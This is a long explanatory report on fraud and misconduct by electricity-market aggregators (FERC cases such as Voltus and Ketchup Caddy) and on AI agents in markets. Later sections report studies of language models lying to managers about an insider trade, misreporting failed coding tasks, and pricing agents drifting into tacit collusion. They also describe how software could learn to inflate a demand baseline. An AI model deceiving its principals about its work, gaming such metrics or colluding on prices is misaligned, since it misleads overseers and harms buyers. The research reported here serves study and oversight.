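Operators can reasonably reply that these payments fund a free or cheap service. Someone who bought five shares through Robinhood saved a commission of about $5 and probably lost a few cents on the price. The SEC found that the loss on price exceeded competitors' commissions only on larger orders. A household might likewise accept a smaller share of its battery's earnings in return for a cheaper battery. Banning every outside payment would take such bargains away from people who gain from them.

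But the people who pay for a free service may not be the ones who benefit from it. Robinhood customers who placed larger orders helped pay for everyone's free trades, and the newspapers in the Bernanke lawsuits received nothing in return for their lower prices. Hidden payments can be defended as a fee only if customers know they are being charged one.

Disclosure answers the objection when customers can use it to work out what they will pay and can switch to another operator. "We keep one-sixth of what your battery earns" is enough for a household to work out that $72 of sales will cost it $12, and to compare that with another operator's fee. The household cannot do this with "We may receive payments from trading partners." It also matters whether the disclosure is where customers look. Robinhood published the order-routing reports that regulators required, but it kept them in a "Disclosure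 Library," while its home page linked to an account of its revenue that left out such payments.

Even disclosing the exact payment can fail to help the customer. A shopper who learns that the operator received $36 still doesn't know about the $425 offer. When a payment could affect the agent's choice, the customer needs to know how much that choice cost them, which requires comparing it with what an agent without the payment would have done. Under American securities rules, a broker that has fully disclosed its payments must still seek the best reasonably available terms. The SEC traces this duty partly to the agent's common-law duty of loyalty.

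One customer's consent also cannot cover another's loss. The household on a newer battery contract may gladly agree to let the operator keep 30% of its revenue, and may gain from the extra sales. Its neighbor on an older contract loses those sales, and has agreed to that only if the operator explained how it chooses between the two households.

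## When customers are misrepresented or misinformed

An operator can keep a hidden fee or payment without lying, but some operators also make false claims to the market or the customer. For example, an aggregator might misrepresent a factory to the market by signing it up for demand response without asking. It might also tell a customer that the program paid nothing and then keep the payment.

When an agent lies to the market about a customer, the customer often loses nothing and may even earn money, because the losses fall on whoever funds the program or competes in it. An agent that lies to the customer breaches its duties to keep the customer informed and to account for the customer's money. Voltus, discussed below, lied to the market about some of its customers and also lied to those customers.

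### How a customer becomes capacity

Most of the cases come from the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), in the central United States, and PJM, further east. Both organizations run power grids and wholesale markets, and both hold capacity auctions in which aggregators compete with power companies.

FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalties* (2024), which concerns a company called Ketchup Caddy, describes how an aggregator sold its customers' demand cuts at MISO. The aggregator registered each customer by submitting its address, meter number, monthly availability and how much demand it could cut. The customer had to be able to hold that cut for at least four hours and respond to at least the first five calls to cut demand in a year. The aggregator then offered the megawatts in an auction each spring. If the auction accepted the offer, MISO paid the aggregator every week from June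 for being ready to cut demand in an emergency.

MISO's rules let an aggregator register only customers whose demand it had a contractual right to reduce, but until October 2021 MISO did not ask for proof of a contract. A MISO employee confirmed this on a phone call with Voltus in 2016, according to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2025). Aggregators must now upload the signature pages of their contracts, which show that the customer agreed but not that it can cut its use by the amount on the form.

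MISO used to accept a "mock test" as evidence of that ability. The test was a graph of the cut a customer could supposedly make. Suppose a factory's meter shows 6 MW in its busiest hour and 1 MW in its quietest. An aggregator could draw a line falling from 6 to 1 and register a cut of 5 MW, even if the quiet hour was on a Sunday when nobody was at work. In March 2019 MISO changed the rule to require aggregators to run a real test or accept a higher penalty for failing to deliver.

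A real test can mean stopping a production line for hours, so neither the customer nor the aggregator is keen on one. Emergencies are also rare. Voltus also signed many customers up for a second emergency program, and MISO never called on them under that program during the period FERC investigated, which ended in June 2020. In a year without calls, a factory that can cut nothing earns the aggregator as much as one that can cut 5 MW.

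### Customers who had never agreed

Philip Mango, a former demand-response salesman, had created the company Ketchup Caddy to sell a car accessory. In 2018 he began using it for an energy business with a friend, the programmer Todd Meinershagen. Meinershagen spent about a year writing a tool that collected customer data from the website of Ameren, an Illinois utility. The site asked users to confirm that the account holder had given permission, but none of the account holders had done so.

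Mango chose customers from this data, and Meinershagen turned their meter readings into graphs for the mock tests. Mango testified that he contacted none of the customers before registering them. He and an associate had concluded that they could not get customers to "agree to take zero percent and us to take 100 percent". MISO had also accepted the company only 48 hours before registration closed. Ketchup Caddy cleared 211.1 MW in 2019, 303.2 MW in 2020 and 372.3 MW in 2021.

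MISO paid the company $1,013,004 before removing it from the market in October 2021. To measure the damage, MISO's independent market monitor reran the three auctions without Ketchup Caddy's offers. Other suppliers would have received $17.6 million more, about 17 times what MISO paid Ketchup Caddy.

The damage was so much larger than the gain because fake capacity lowers the price for every seller. Suppose a grid operator needs 1,000 MW and would have paid $12 per MW per day. A company offers 20 MW that does not exist, and the price falls to $10. The company collects $200 a day. Genuine suppliers now sell 980 MW for $9,800 instead of 1,000 MW for $12,000, so they lose $2,200. Buyers pay $2,000 less, but they are missing 20 MW of the capacity meant to protect them against blackouts.

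The registered businesses had delegated nothing to Ketchup Caddy, so they were its principals only on paper. They may still have lost the chance to enroll through an honest aggregator. MISO rejected some of Ketchup Caddy's registrations because another company had already enrolled those customers, and the same check could have stopped an aggregator from later registering a business that Ketchup Caddy had enrolled.

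FERC ordered Ketchup Caddy to pay a $25 million penalty, and Mango to pay a $1.5 million penalty and return $506,502. Meinershagen had already settled for about $525,000. Mango admitted keeping Meinershagen "in the dark" about the lack of contact with customers. The penalties against Ketchup Caddy and Mango were still pending in November 2026, according to FERC's *All Civil Penalty Actions 2025*.

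Voltus is a more complicated case because it was an established aggregator with real customers. It registered some businesses that had never signed a contract, and registered others for bigger cuts than they had agreed to make. It registered one customer for a cut of 21 MW when the contract estimated 7.5 MW. Its staff also wrote a program called Scranta, which submitted tens of millions of possible account numbers to Ameren's website and saved the data whenever a number was real. The table shows how much of the capacity Voltus sold came from businesses without contracts or exceeded the contracted amount.

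| Year beginning in June | Uncontracted or above contract | Share of Voltus's capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 219 MW | 96% |
| 2018 | 295 MW | 49% |
| 2019 | 326 MW | 45% |
| 2020 | 231 MW | 29% |

The first year's share is so high because nearly all of Voltus's customers pulled out when the auction price turned out to be low.

Voltus described its approach as selling from a "pipeline". It expected to sign up real customers between the April auction and the start of the year in June, and to swap them in for the others. Selling something before you have it is an ordinary business practice. MISO had let Voltus replace customers who dropped out, but Voltus never told MISO that some of the customers it was replacing had not signed anything. It replaced only 22% of the unsupported capacity in the 2018 year and 46% in the 2019 year.

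The pipeline also does not explain some of the registrations. One company told Voltus in December 2017 that its facilities "cannot reduce power at all", but Voltus registered it again for the following year. Another company's plant had closed permanently months before Voltus registered it for 2020.

Voltus also found a way to avoid being called on, which defeated the purpose of paying it to be available. It registered most of its uncontracted customers in both emergency programs. MISO's rules then allowed it to list them as unavailable in the first program, and it could offer zero megawatts in the second. Its staff discussed this as a way to "ensure" that the uncontracted capacity would not have to respond.

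In the January 2025 settlement, Voltus agreed to return $7.1 million and pay a $10.9 million penalty. Its former chief executive, Gregg Dixon, agreed to pay $1 million and leave the board. Both accepted the facts in the order without admitting or denying the violations. FERC's enforcement staff concluded that Dixon had committed fraud and that Voltus had broken MISO's rules. The order does not estimate how much rival suppliers lost.

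### Savings that belonged to someone else

American Efficient, a company in Durham, North Carolina, sold energy efficiency as capacity. PJM and MISO paid for this because efficient products such as refrigerators use less power at all times, including during peaks. The seller had to own the reduction in demand or have a contractual right to control it.

The company bought sales data from retailers and manufacturers, usually for a few cents per item, calculated the expected savings, and sold those savings in the capacity auctions. It did not install any appliances or sign contracts with the people who used them. In one example from FERC's case, Home Depot received 15 cents for reporting the sale of a $10,619 refrigerator (INDY Week, 2026). Home Depot could spend the 15 cents however it liked and did not have to discount or promote the refrigerator.

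FERC objected that American Efficient had no right to sell the savings and had done nothing to produce them. Troutman Energy Report, a law firm's newsletter, says PJM paid the company about $465.8 million in capacity payments over more than ten years, and MISO paid it about $15.5 million. The company also received $26.9 million for "overperformance" during a winter storm in 2022. FERC's chairman, Swett (2026), wrote that this bonus should have gone to generators that had actually performed well during the storm.

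In April 2026 FERC (2026) ordered American Efficient to pay a $722 million penalty and return about $410 million, and estimated that consumers had lost nearly $500 million. The company had told grid operators that its program lowered prices, but FERC found that this was false. In the Ketchup Caddy case, by contrast, FERC identified rival suppliers as the victims, because the fake offers had lowered the price.

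American Efficient denies wrongdoing. It argues that its agreements with retailers gave it the right to sell the savings, and that PJM knew how the program worked. According to Carolina Journal's *Durham Energy Firm Files Bankruptcy After $1.1B FERC Fraud Order*, the company says PJM approved its participation more than 30 times. It also says that no rule required it to prove that the savings would not have happened anyway, and that many small payments persuade retailers to stock efficient products.

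Some of this defense has outside support. Ari Peskoe, who directs the Electricity Law Initiative at Harvard Law School, questioned whether the rules required the connection to retail customers that FERC relied on. He wrote that "conduct that looks bad" can still be legal. But reading the contracts in American Efficient's favor would not resolve the whole case, because FERC also found that the company failed to tell PJM that two other grid operators, MISO and ISO New England, had expelled it from their capacity markets.

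No court has yet decided whether the company committed fraud. In November 2025, a federal judge refused to halt FERC's proceedings, noting that the government would have to prove its case anew to a jury before collecting a penalty (Troutman Energy Report). The company announced no payment by the June 2026 deadline and filed for bankruptcy in July (Sorg, 2026, *North Carolina Energy Company Accused of Fraud Files for Bankruptcy*). INDY Week reports assets of $1 million to $10 million and liabilities of $1.4 billion, so consumers may recover very little even if FERC wins.

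In a related case, a federal appeals court in February 2026 upheld PJM's decision to stop accepting energy efficiency in its capacity auctions, according to Troutman Energy Report's *DC Circuit Upholds PJM's Sunset of EER Participation in Capacity Auctions* (2026). Affirmed Energy, a subsidiary of American Efficient, asked the Supreme Court for more time to challenge that ruling (*Application for Extension of Time to File Petition*, 2026). Winning that challenge would not cancel the penalty.

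### Exaggerated cuts

An aggregator can also lie about how much a willing customer can cut its electricity use. Enerwise Global Technologies represented the Maryland Stadium Authority, which runs the Camden Yards baseball park in Baltimore. In September 2010 PJM announced that a test emergency would begin in two hours. Enerwise told the authority to "turn on everything" it could, and the stadium lights came on. Higher use before the test raised the baseline, so switching the lights off would count as a reduction.

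Enerwise had also exaggerated what the stadium's backup generators could do, according to Mondaq's *Enerwise Global Technologies, Inc*. The authority had two generators that shut down when they ran at the same time, so it could use only one, which supplied 1.8 MW. For a test in 2009, Enerwise had an engineer rig up a temporary fix so that both could run together. It then registered the stadium for 4.6 MW.

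Unlike Ketchup Caddy, Enerwise acted for a real principal, the stadium authority, which stood to share in the payments. Enerwise was loyal to it in the sense that the false baseline would have earned them both more. Whoever funded PJM's program bore the cost, and in a real emergency the grid would have been short of power that had been paid for. Enerwise returned $20,726, paid a $780,000 penalty and agreed to spend $500,000 on metering and control equipment.

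A paper mill in Rumford, Maine, normally produced most of its own electricity. In 2007, on the advice of the consultancy Competitive Energy Services, it ran its generator at a lower level and bought more power from the grid while New England's grid operator was measuring its baseline. This raised the baseline, so when the mill returned to normal, it collected payments for the apparent reduction.

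Suppose such a mill uses 100 MW, of which it generates 90 and buys 10. If it generates only 50 MW during the baseline period, it has to buy 50. When it goes back to generating 90, its purchases fall by 40 MW, although its normal operation hasn't changed. New England's electricity customers paid for this kind of reduction and got no extra relief.

FERC began public proceedings in July 2012 over what Mondaq calls "phantom load reductions". It later ordered Competitive Energy Services to pay $7.5 million and its managing partner, Richard Silkman, to pay $1.25 million. They contested the case in federal court. The mill's owner settled separately for a $10 million penalty.

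FERC treats overstated capacity much more leniently when it does not find manipulation, which requires intent or recklessness. The owners of a New York power plant tested a generator in configurations they did not expect to use, and sold more capacity than it could provide. According to FERC, in 2026 they admitted breaking the rules, returned $626,642 and paid $185,000 in penalties. Their penalty was less than a third of the amount they returned, while Enerwise's was about 38 times the amount it returned.

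### How the false claims came to light

| Company | False claims began | What exposed them | FERC's order | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enerwise | August 2009 | Stadium lights came on before a test | June 2013 | Almost 4 years |
| Ketchup Caddy | Early 2019 | Anonymous tip to MISO's hotline | December 2024 | Almost 6 years |
| Voltus | Late 2016 or early 2017 | FERC's order does not say | January 2025 | About 8 years |
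| American Efficient | 2014, according to FERC | Independent market monitors alerted FERC | April 2026 | About 12 years |

FERC opened its Enerwise investigation only two months after the stadium lights came on. A lit stadium is easier to notice than a wrong number on a registration form. Dixon seems to have understood that a conspicuous error would draw attention. When an employee proposed registering a customer for 131 MW although its contract was for 10 MW, Dixon told the employee to hold off because it "would trigger phone calls".

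People inside the industry were better placed to notice than the unwitting customers, who received no statements and expected no payments. A contractor who handled Voltus's registrations warned Dixon in early 2017 that registering more capacity than customers could provide might lead to an investigation. The contractor, who left that spring, said Dixon responded by questioning whether he was suited to a start-up.

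Grid operators also failed to learn from each other. According to INDY Week, ISO New England partially disqualified an American Efficient subsidiary after auctions in 2018 because the company could not show that its business model worked. MISO disqualified the company in 2021, but PJM was still paying it for its performance in a storm the following year.

### Software that registers and bids by itself

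People and companies made all of these false claims. Scranta and Meinershagen's tool collected the data, but Dixon and Mango decided how to use it. The cases therefore cannot show how often software would falsely register customers on its own, but they show which conditions made false claims profitable. Most of those conditions would be the same for software.

Dixon told his team to collect account numbers instead of closing deals, because capacity that cleared "gets paid – whether we eventually ink it or not". A developer could accidentally give software the same goal by rewarding it for every megawatt that clears. If the reward doesn't depend on a customer's consent, asking for it only slows the software down. An aggregator used to be able to register only as many customers as it could find and persuade. Software that can fill in forms with stolen or guessed data removes that limit.

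Learning from experience would not correct the problem, because a false registration looks like a true one until an emergency occurs. A program that tried both would be paid the same for each, and the false ones would cost less to obtain.

Raising a baseline could be even easier for software to discover. Suppose a program sets a household's baseline for six o'clock at its average use at that hour over the previous ten weekdays, and pays $2 per kWh for reductions below it. Using an extra kWh at six on each of those days raises the baseline by 1 kWh. The extra electricity costs $1.50 at 15 cents per kWh, and a single call then pays the household an extra $2.

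A household with a battery can do this for less. Its agent can charge the battery at six instead of noon and use the energy later, so the household pays only the difference in price between the two hours and the cost of a little lost energy. If power costs 5 cents more at six, ten evenings cost an extra 50 cents, plus the losses. The agent could find this strategy by trying different charging times and keeping the one that brought in the most money, even if it has no concept of a baseline.

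Investigators would also find less evidence of intent. In the Voltus and Ketchup Caddy cases, FERC drew on emails, chat messages, and testimony from people who understood what they were doing. When software does the trading, there is no colleague to object or call a hotline. But a complete log of the software's inputs and decisions could be better evidence than a manager's memory, if the operator keeps it and its entries can be trusted.

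Software makes real tests easier. A factory has to stop work for one, but a home battery can discharge for an hour on request, and the meter will show whether it did. Battery aggregators therefore have less excuse for relying on mock tests. Grid operators could also notify customers directly when a company registers them. Such a notice would probably have exposed Ketchup Caddy within weeks, but not Enerwise, whose customer was already taking part.

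### False reports to the principal

Voltus also misled real customers about what their capacity had earned. After the low auction price in 2017, it asked its customers whether they still wanted to take part, and all but one said no. Voltus still listed their capacity as available for most of the year and kept the $119,678 that MISO paid for it. It told some of the customers that "no payments were available due to the low prices".

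The explanation was easy to believe because it was partly true. The price was low, and payments came to only about $550 per MW for the whole year. A business that had offered 1 MW would have had little reason to investigate. It also did not know that Voltus was still selling the business's promise to cut demand.

Language models can produce false reports of this kind without being told to. In an early demonstration by the research group Apollo Research, *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023), OpenAI's GPT-4 managed a simulated share portfolio. Its manager had told it that trading on inside information was unacceptable, but also wrote that the company was doing badly and needed better results. A colleague then passed on a tip about an unannounced merger.

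GPT-4 traded on the tip in roughly three-quarters of runs. In about nine out of ten of those, it then gave its manager another reason for the trade, such as market trends. When the manager asked directly whether it had known about the merger beforehand, it usually said no. The researchers could tell this was a lie because, in a private space for reasoning, GPT-4 had identified the tip as inside information.

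The portfolio gained from the trade, so GPT-4 was not stealing from its principal. But its false report left the firm with a legal risk it did not know about and took away the manager's chance to reverse the trade. The experiment tested a model that is now long out of date, in one scenario designed to elicit misconduct, so its rates don't estimate how often trading agents lie in ordinary use.

For its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI gave models impossible coding tasks, such as ones where a necessary tool was missing, and counted how often they misrepresented what they had done. Its o3 model did so in 47% of cases and GPT-5, in its reasoning mode, in 17%. When the models had to work with a faulty web browser, the rates were 61% for o3 and 11% for GPT-5.

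Similarly, an agent that cannot reach the electricity market one evening can tell the household that it sold nothing, or it can report the sale it was supposed to make. The false report would mislead the household whether the agent was hiding its failure or had produced the kind of report that usually follows a sale.

Training can reduce this behavior. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI taught models to read and apply written rules against deceiving people. They measured how often the models took "covert actions", meaning that they deliberately withheld or distorted information that mattered to their task. The rate fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for the smaller o4-mini. Part of the improvement may be misleading, because the trained models more often recognized that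 they were being tested, and they behaved better when they did.

These tests involved code, web searches and invented office work, so their percentages do not apply to agents that trade for households. Both companies have also replaced the models tested. The tests are more useful as a warning against relying on an agent's own account of its work, especially when the task has failed.

A household is safer relying on records that the agent did not write, such as the meter readings and the market operator's record of payments. If the agent reports selling 8 kWh at 30 cents and the meter shows that nothing left the house, the report is false. This check is weaker for a household in a large pool, because the market's record shows only the pool's total payment and the household depends on the operator to report its share honestly.

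## When agents keep prices high without agreeing to

A household can check a reported sale against its meter and the market's payment records, but it cannot tell from them whether the price was competitive. If every seller charges 40 cents per kWh when competition would have brought the price down to 30, a loyal agent buying for the household still pays 40 cents, even though nobody has lied to the household or taken a secret payment.

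Sellers that agree on a high price form a cartel. In tacit collusion, they keep the price high without an agreement because each expects the others to respond to a price cut with cuts of their own. Buyers lose the same amount either way, but antitrust law generally requires an agreement for a violation, as Lee (2026) notes in *Who Leads and Who Collects*.

Prices can also be high for reasons unrelated to rivals' reactions. When a power line is full, the only generator on the far side has market power because buyers there have no alternative. Other sellers keep a high price because they never tested a lower one enough to learn whether it would be more profitable.

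| Why the price is high | Do sellers agree on it? | Would a price cut pay at first? | Would rivals punish it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartel | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Tacit collusion | No | Yes | Yes |
| Market power | No | No | No need to |
| Failed learning | No | Yes | No |

### The temptation to undercut

Suppose two sellers offer similar products that cost them $1 a unit. A seller that charges *p* while its rival charges *q* sells 10 − 2*p* + *q* units. If it raises its price by $1, it sells two fewer units, because one customer switches to the rival and another stops buying.

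The seller's profit is (*p* − 1)(10 − 2*p* + *q*), which is highest at *p* = (12 + *q*)/4. If both sellers follow this rule, their prices settle at $4, where each sells 6 units and earns $18. This competitive price is four times the cost because the products differ, which gives each seller some market power without collusion.

If both charge $5.50, each sells 4.5 units and earns $20.25, which maximizes their combined earnings. The sellers together gain $4.50, while buyers lose $15.75. Buyers pay $1.50 more on each of the 9 units they still buy, or $13.50, and lose the $2.25 they would have gained from the 3 units they no longer buy.

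Each seller has an incentive to undercut the other. If one drops its price to $4 while the other stays at $5.50, it earns $22.50 and its rival earns $13.50. The high price would not hold if they competed for only one round.

Repetition can make cutting the price unprofitable. Suppose a seller expects its rival to respond to any price cut by going back to $4 for good. A seller that cuts then gains $2.25 once and loses $2.25 in every later round. If the seller gives each round's profit *d* times the weight of the previous round's, the later rounds have a combined weight of *d*/(1 − *d*) relative to the current one, which reaches 1 when *d* is 0.5. Holding the high price is therefore at least as profitable as cutting if *d* is 0.5 or more.

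*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a model of this kind, in which a seller can undercut only to the competitive price. The most profitable undercut here, however, is to $4.375, which earns $22.78 and raises the threshold to about 0.53. A price closer to the competitive one is easier to sustain. At $5, each seller earns $20. A seller who cuts to $4 gains only $1 and then loses $2 a round, so a weight of one-third is enough.

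Sellers also have to notice each other's price cuts. If a rival notices a cut with probability *r*, the threshold in this example becomes 1/(1 + *r*). It rises to 0.67 if the rival misses half the cuts and to 0.91 if it misses nine in ten. Conditions in a five-minute market favor collusion, because trading software barely discounts the next round and can often see the last price.

In the model, patient sellers can sustain $5.50, $4 or many prices in between, so it does not predict that they will collude. Only experiments can show which price a given program will reach.

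### The first learning programs

Most later experiments build on one that Emilio Calvano and three co-authors published in 2020. In it, competing programs set prices using Q-learning, a trial-and-error method. Each program keeps an estimate of the long-run value of every price it could charge, given the prices in the last round. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another at random, less often over time.

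The two-seller model shows how such a program can learn to avoid price wars. With a weight of 0.95 on the next round, earning $20.25 forever is worth $405 and earning $18 forever is worth $360. Suppose the program estimates that a cut to $4 is worth $400. It makes the cut and earns $22.50, but this starts a price war. If it gives new experience a weight of 15%, its estimate becomes 0.85 × 400 + 0.15 × (22.50 + 0.95 × 360), or about $395. After this happens enough times, the program stops cutting its price.

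The pricing programs studied by Calvano and his co-authors learned to charge more than the competitive price, although they could not communicate and nobody had told them to collude. According to Lee's review of the research, the programs also punished price cuts and then returned to the high price. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) repeated the test by forcing one program to cut its price for a single round. The rival responded with a cut 1.3 times as large, and the first program lost money overall.

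The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations. According to Lee, Assad and co-authors (2024) found that profit margins rose after both stations in a local two-station market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. If the software had merely forecast demand better, a station that adopted it alone should have seen its margin rise too. The pattern fits tacit collusion, but we cannot tell from margins alone whether either station would have punished a price cut.

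### Programs that stop learning too soon

Other economists, including Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin, argue that some of these programs keep prices high because they failed to learn to compete, not because they learned to collude. Each program experiments at random while its rival does the same. Suppose one tries the ideal undercut of $4.375 just as its rival tries $2. It earns about $11 instead of $22.78, rates $4.375 as a bad price, and may stop experimenting before it corrects that rating.

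Calvano's side can reply that a program that had merely failed to learn would have no reason to punish a price cut. Researchers still disagree about how much a reaction to a forced cut proves, but Tran and Yu found that each explanation was right in a different market. In the pricing game, Q-learning programs punished cuts. In a simulated stock market, the same kind of program held back its trades almost as much as a cartel would, but when one program traded more aggressively, it earned more and its rival did not react.

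A program that considered only the current round, and so could not be deterred by later punishment, traded even less aggressively. Random price movements had made aggressive trades look bad, and the programs had stopped making them. The bias disappeared when the programs also calculated what their other options would have earned. Fortune had described an earlier study of such trading bots as showing AI just smart enough, and stupid enough, to form cartels. In Tran and Yu's noisy market, the learning bias was enough to discourage aggressive trading without any threat of punishment.

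Buyers can wait a long time for failed learning to correct itself. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) ran seven standard learning methods against each other in a market where the cheapest seller wins every customer. Excluding pairings with one unusually optimistic method, 20 of 21 ended at competitive prices. But pairs that learned only from their own profits took a median of 600,000 rounds to get there, which is almost six years at one price every five minutes. Pairs that used their rival's price to work out what every other price would have earned needed at most 10,000 rounds, or about five weeks.

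### Language models as pricing agents

Language models can keep prices high without years of trial and error in each market. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes an experiment in which Sara Fish and co-authors had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. The agents could not communicate and did not have the demand formula. They had past prices, their own sales and profits, and notes they had left themselves. They soon charged prices above the competitive level.

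Small changes in the instructions affected prices. Agents told to avoid anything that undermined profitability set higher prices than agents told that a lower price could increase sales. Fish and co-authors also reset finished games to an earlier round and replaced an agent's notes with worries about a price war. The agent then set higher prices, so these worries were at least part of the cause.

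When Garra repeated the experiment with the cheaper model DeepSeek-V3.1, the effect was weaker. Prices exceeded the competitive level in 76% of games with the first prompt and 29% with the second.

Keppo and colleagues studied what happens when the sellers differ. Their agents ran on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and were prompted to give the next round's profit a weight of 0.95 if patient or zero if impatient. Each market ran ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds. With two sellers, the competitive price was $1.47, and a monopolist would charge $1.92.

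| Sellers | Average price | Above $1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | $1.80 | 22% |
| Two impatient agents | $1.47 | about 0% |
| One patient, one impatient | $1.62 | 10% |
| Two patient, one unable to see its rival's prices | $1.58 | 7% |
| Two patient, one running on a smaller model | $1.78 | 21% |
| Patient agent and a Q-learning program that kept learning | $1.58 | 8% |
| Patient agent and a Q-learning program that had stopped learning | $1.51 | 2% |
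| Three patient agents | $2.00 | 36% |
| Four patient agents | $1.63 | 11% |
| Five patient agents | $1.51 | 3% |

These results mostly follow the theory. In a typical game with unequal data, the agent that could not see its rival's prices stayed at $1.60 and did not respond when the rival tried to go higher. The rival then stopped trying and undercut it at $1.55. Unequal model size made little difference to the price, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one eventually followed. However, they took more than twice as long to settle as two models of equal size.

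In a typical game between a patient and an impatient agent, the patient one charged about $1.65 and the impatient one $1.60. An agent that cared only about the current round should have charged about $1.55 against the patient agent's $1.65. Some of the 10% increase may therefore reflect imperfect pricing by the impatient agent.

The figures for larger markets overstate how close extra competitors brought prices to the competitive level, because Keppo and colleagues compared every price with the two-seller benchmark. The competitive price falls as sellers join. Lee, who used the same demand formula, puts it at $1.33 for four sellers, and the formula gives about $1.37 for three and $1.31 for five. Prices were above these levels by 46% with three agents, 23% with four and 15% with five.

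Three agents charged $2.00, exactly what a monopolist owning all three firms would charge, though they might have chosen it because it is a round number. Four agents raised prices about as much as two did. Five agents never settled on a stable price. Their figure is the lowest price in the final round, so their average price in that round was higher.

Two patient agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini charged $2.31 on average, 57% above the competitive price of $1.47. This was also well above the monopoly price, so the agents were not colluding skillfully. Agents can harm buyers a great deal without gaining much for their own side. If both charged $2.31, they would earn only about 7% more than at $1.47, because so many customers would stop buying.

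### Telling agents not to collude

An instruction to avoid collusion worked very well in this game. It lowered the patient GPT-5-mini agents' prices from $2.31 to $1.04, barely above their cost of $1. But Keppo and colleagues point out that companies may have little incentive to add such an instruction, and regulators may be unable to verify that they have.

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) simulated companies that chose how much of several products to sell. The agents could collude by dividing the products among themselves, and they did so severely in half of the games. A written ban on collusion made no reliable difference, but severe cases fell to 5.6% when a system outside the agents looked for signs of collusion in the market results and imposed penalties. Garra found that a warning lowered prices but left them above the competitive level, while making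 agents pay expected damages brought prices close to that level.

### Markets with several models

Competing shops may well use pricing agents built by different companies. In October 2026 Lee tested cheap models from four such companies in markets with four sellers. Lee measured collusion as the share of a monopoly's extra profit that the sellers captured. Four Claude agents captured 79%, four Gemini agents 72% and four DeepSeek agents 24%. Four GPT agents captured none because they priced too high, not because they competed. Their average price drifted to $2.62, above the monopoly price of $2.05, and customers left.

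Mixing models did not reliably protect buyers. Agents captured an average of 31% of the monopoly gain in markets with two or more models and 40% in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The combination of agents mattered more. Two Gemini and two Claude agents captured 92%, more than either model did alone, while one of each captured 2%.

Gemini opened at $3.00 in every game, above the other models' average opening prices. It then lowered its price but still settled at the highest one. Gemini earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek agents it traded against, because they priced a few cents below it. A law that penalized only the seller that kept the price up would therefore miss the sellers that profited most.

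It is unclear how much of this was tacit collusion in the strict sense. After the first 30 rounds, Gemini and Claude cut their own prices in response to a new undercut only about one time in five. When a market was at the monopoly price, a seller could have raised its profit by about 70% for one round by undercutting to $1.50. Since undercutting was seldom punished, sellers that passed up this gain were probably keeping their prices high out of habit.

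How an operator sets up an agent can matter as much as the choice of model. In experiments by Bichler and colleagues, pairs of language models kept prices high when they saw a full history of both sellers' prices and set a new price every round. When the models instead saw a summary of their own profits and chose a range of prices for the next 25 rounds, competition drove prices down. An auditor who examined only the model and its prompt would miss this difference.

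### Would anyone punish a price cut?

Tran and Yu developed a direct test, also published in October 2026. They copy a running market, force one agent in the copy to cut its price for a single round, and compare its rival's next prices with those in the original. For example, if both agents charge $1.81 and one drops to $1.63, a rival that matches the cut charges $1.63 in the copy and still charges $1.81 in the original.

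Sellers normally respond somewhat to a rival's price cut even without collusion. In the two-seller model above, a seller that only maximizes its current profit lowers its price by 25 cents when its rival cuts by $1. Tran and Yu therefore count only larger responses as punishment, and also check whether the rival's cut was profitable.

In one experiment, small language models trained against two kinds of opponent. One opponent copied the model's last price, as cwiBroker did in Power TAC, and the model learned to keep prices high. The other often undercut the model, which learned to match the cuts. When each trained model then faced a copy of itself, both pairs charged about twice their cost and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit.

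The difference between the pairs showed up only in the test. Agents trained against the copying opponent ignored a 10% price cut, so either agent would have profited from making one. Those trained against the undercutting opponent matched the cut in full, and it lost money. But training against the undercutting opponent produced pairs that enforced a high price in only four of nine attempts, and even in those four, cuts of up to 5% were profitable.

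Of nine untrained pricing agents, only the one running on GPT-5.2 punished price cuts, and it reached cartel-like prices in just two of eight sessions. Other models wrote about price wars in up to 16% of their responses but never retaliated. Reading an agent's reasoning is therefore a poor way to tell whether it is colluding. An auditor who cannot copy a live market needs other methods, such as regret tests, which estimate how much more a seller could have earned at other prices.

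Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) shows how easily tacit collusion can turn into a cartel. Three to eight agents with the same costs set prices in a simulated market, each instructed to maximize its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round.

Without the channel, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny on a public listings board. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but sellers with identical costs would also tend to charge identical prices if they competed hard. Anthropic did not report how far the prices were above cost or what would have happened if an agent had cut its price.

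### Learning agents in electricity auctions

Electricity auctions seem well suited to tacit collusion because the same few generators bid against each other every day. In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026) trained four simulated generators to bid on a small grid in 18 markets, which differed in demand, costs and whether power lines could reach capacity. They then examined three of the most suspicious markets.

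Seredyński and Tsaousoglou forced one generator to bid for immediate profit only. In two of the three markets, both with low demand, other generators lowered their bids, the first generator's profit fell, and bids then recovered. In the third market, no generator punished the deviation. The price there was also high, but they attribute it to market power.

Market power also explains part of the price in the other two. When the researchers retrained the generators with almost no memory and almost no weight on future profit, the punishment disappeared, but bids did not fall consistently because full power lines made high bids profitable anyway. Markups were much smaller in simulations where the lines never filled up, so building more lines could help buyers more than detecting collusion would.

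The experiment is better evidence that collusion can emerge than of how often it will. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou picked markets where they expected to find it and kept demand constant, which makes a rival's behavior easier to interpret. During training, the software that evaluated each generator's bids could use information about the whole market. Independent rivals would not have that information, though a vendor that trained bidding agents for all of them might.

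### Who pays and who gains

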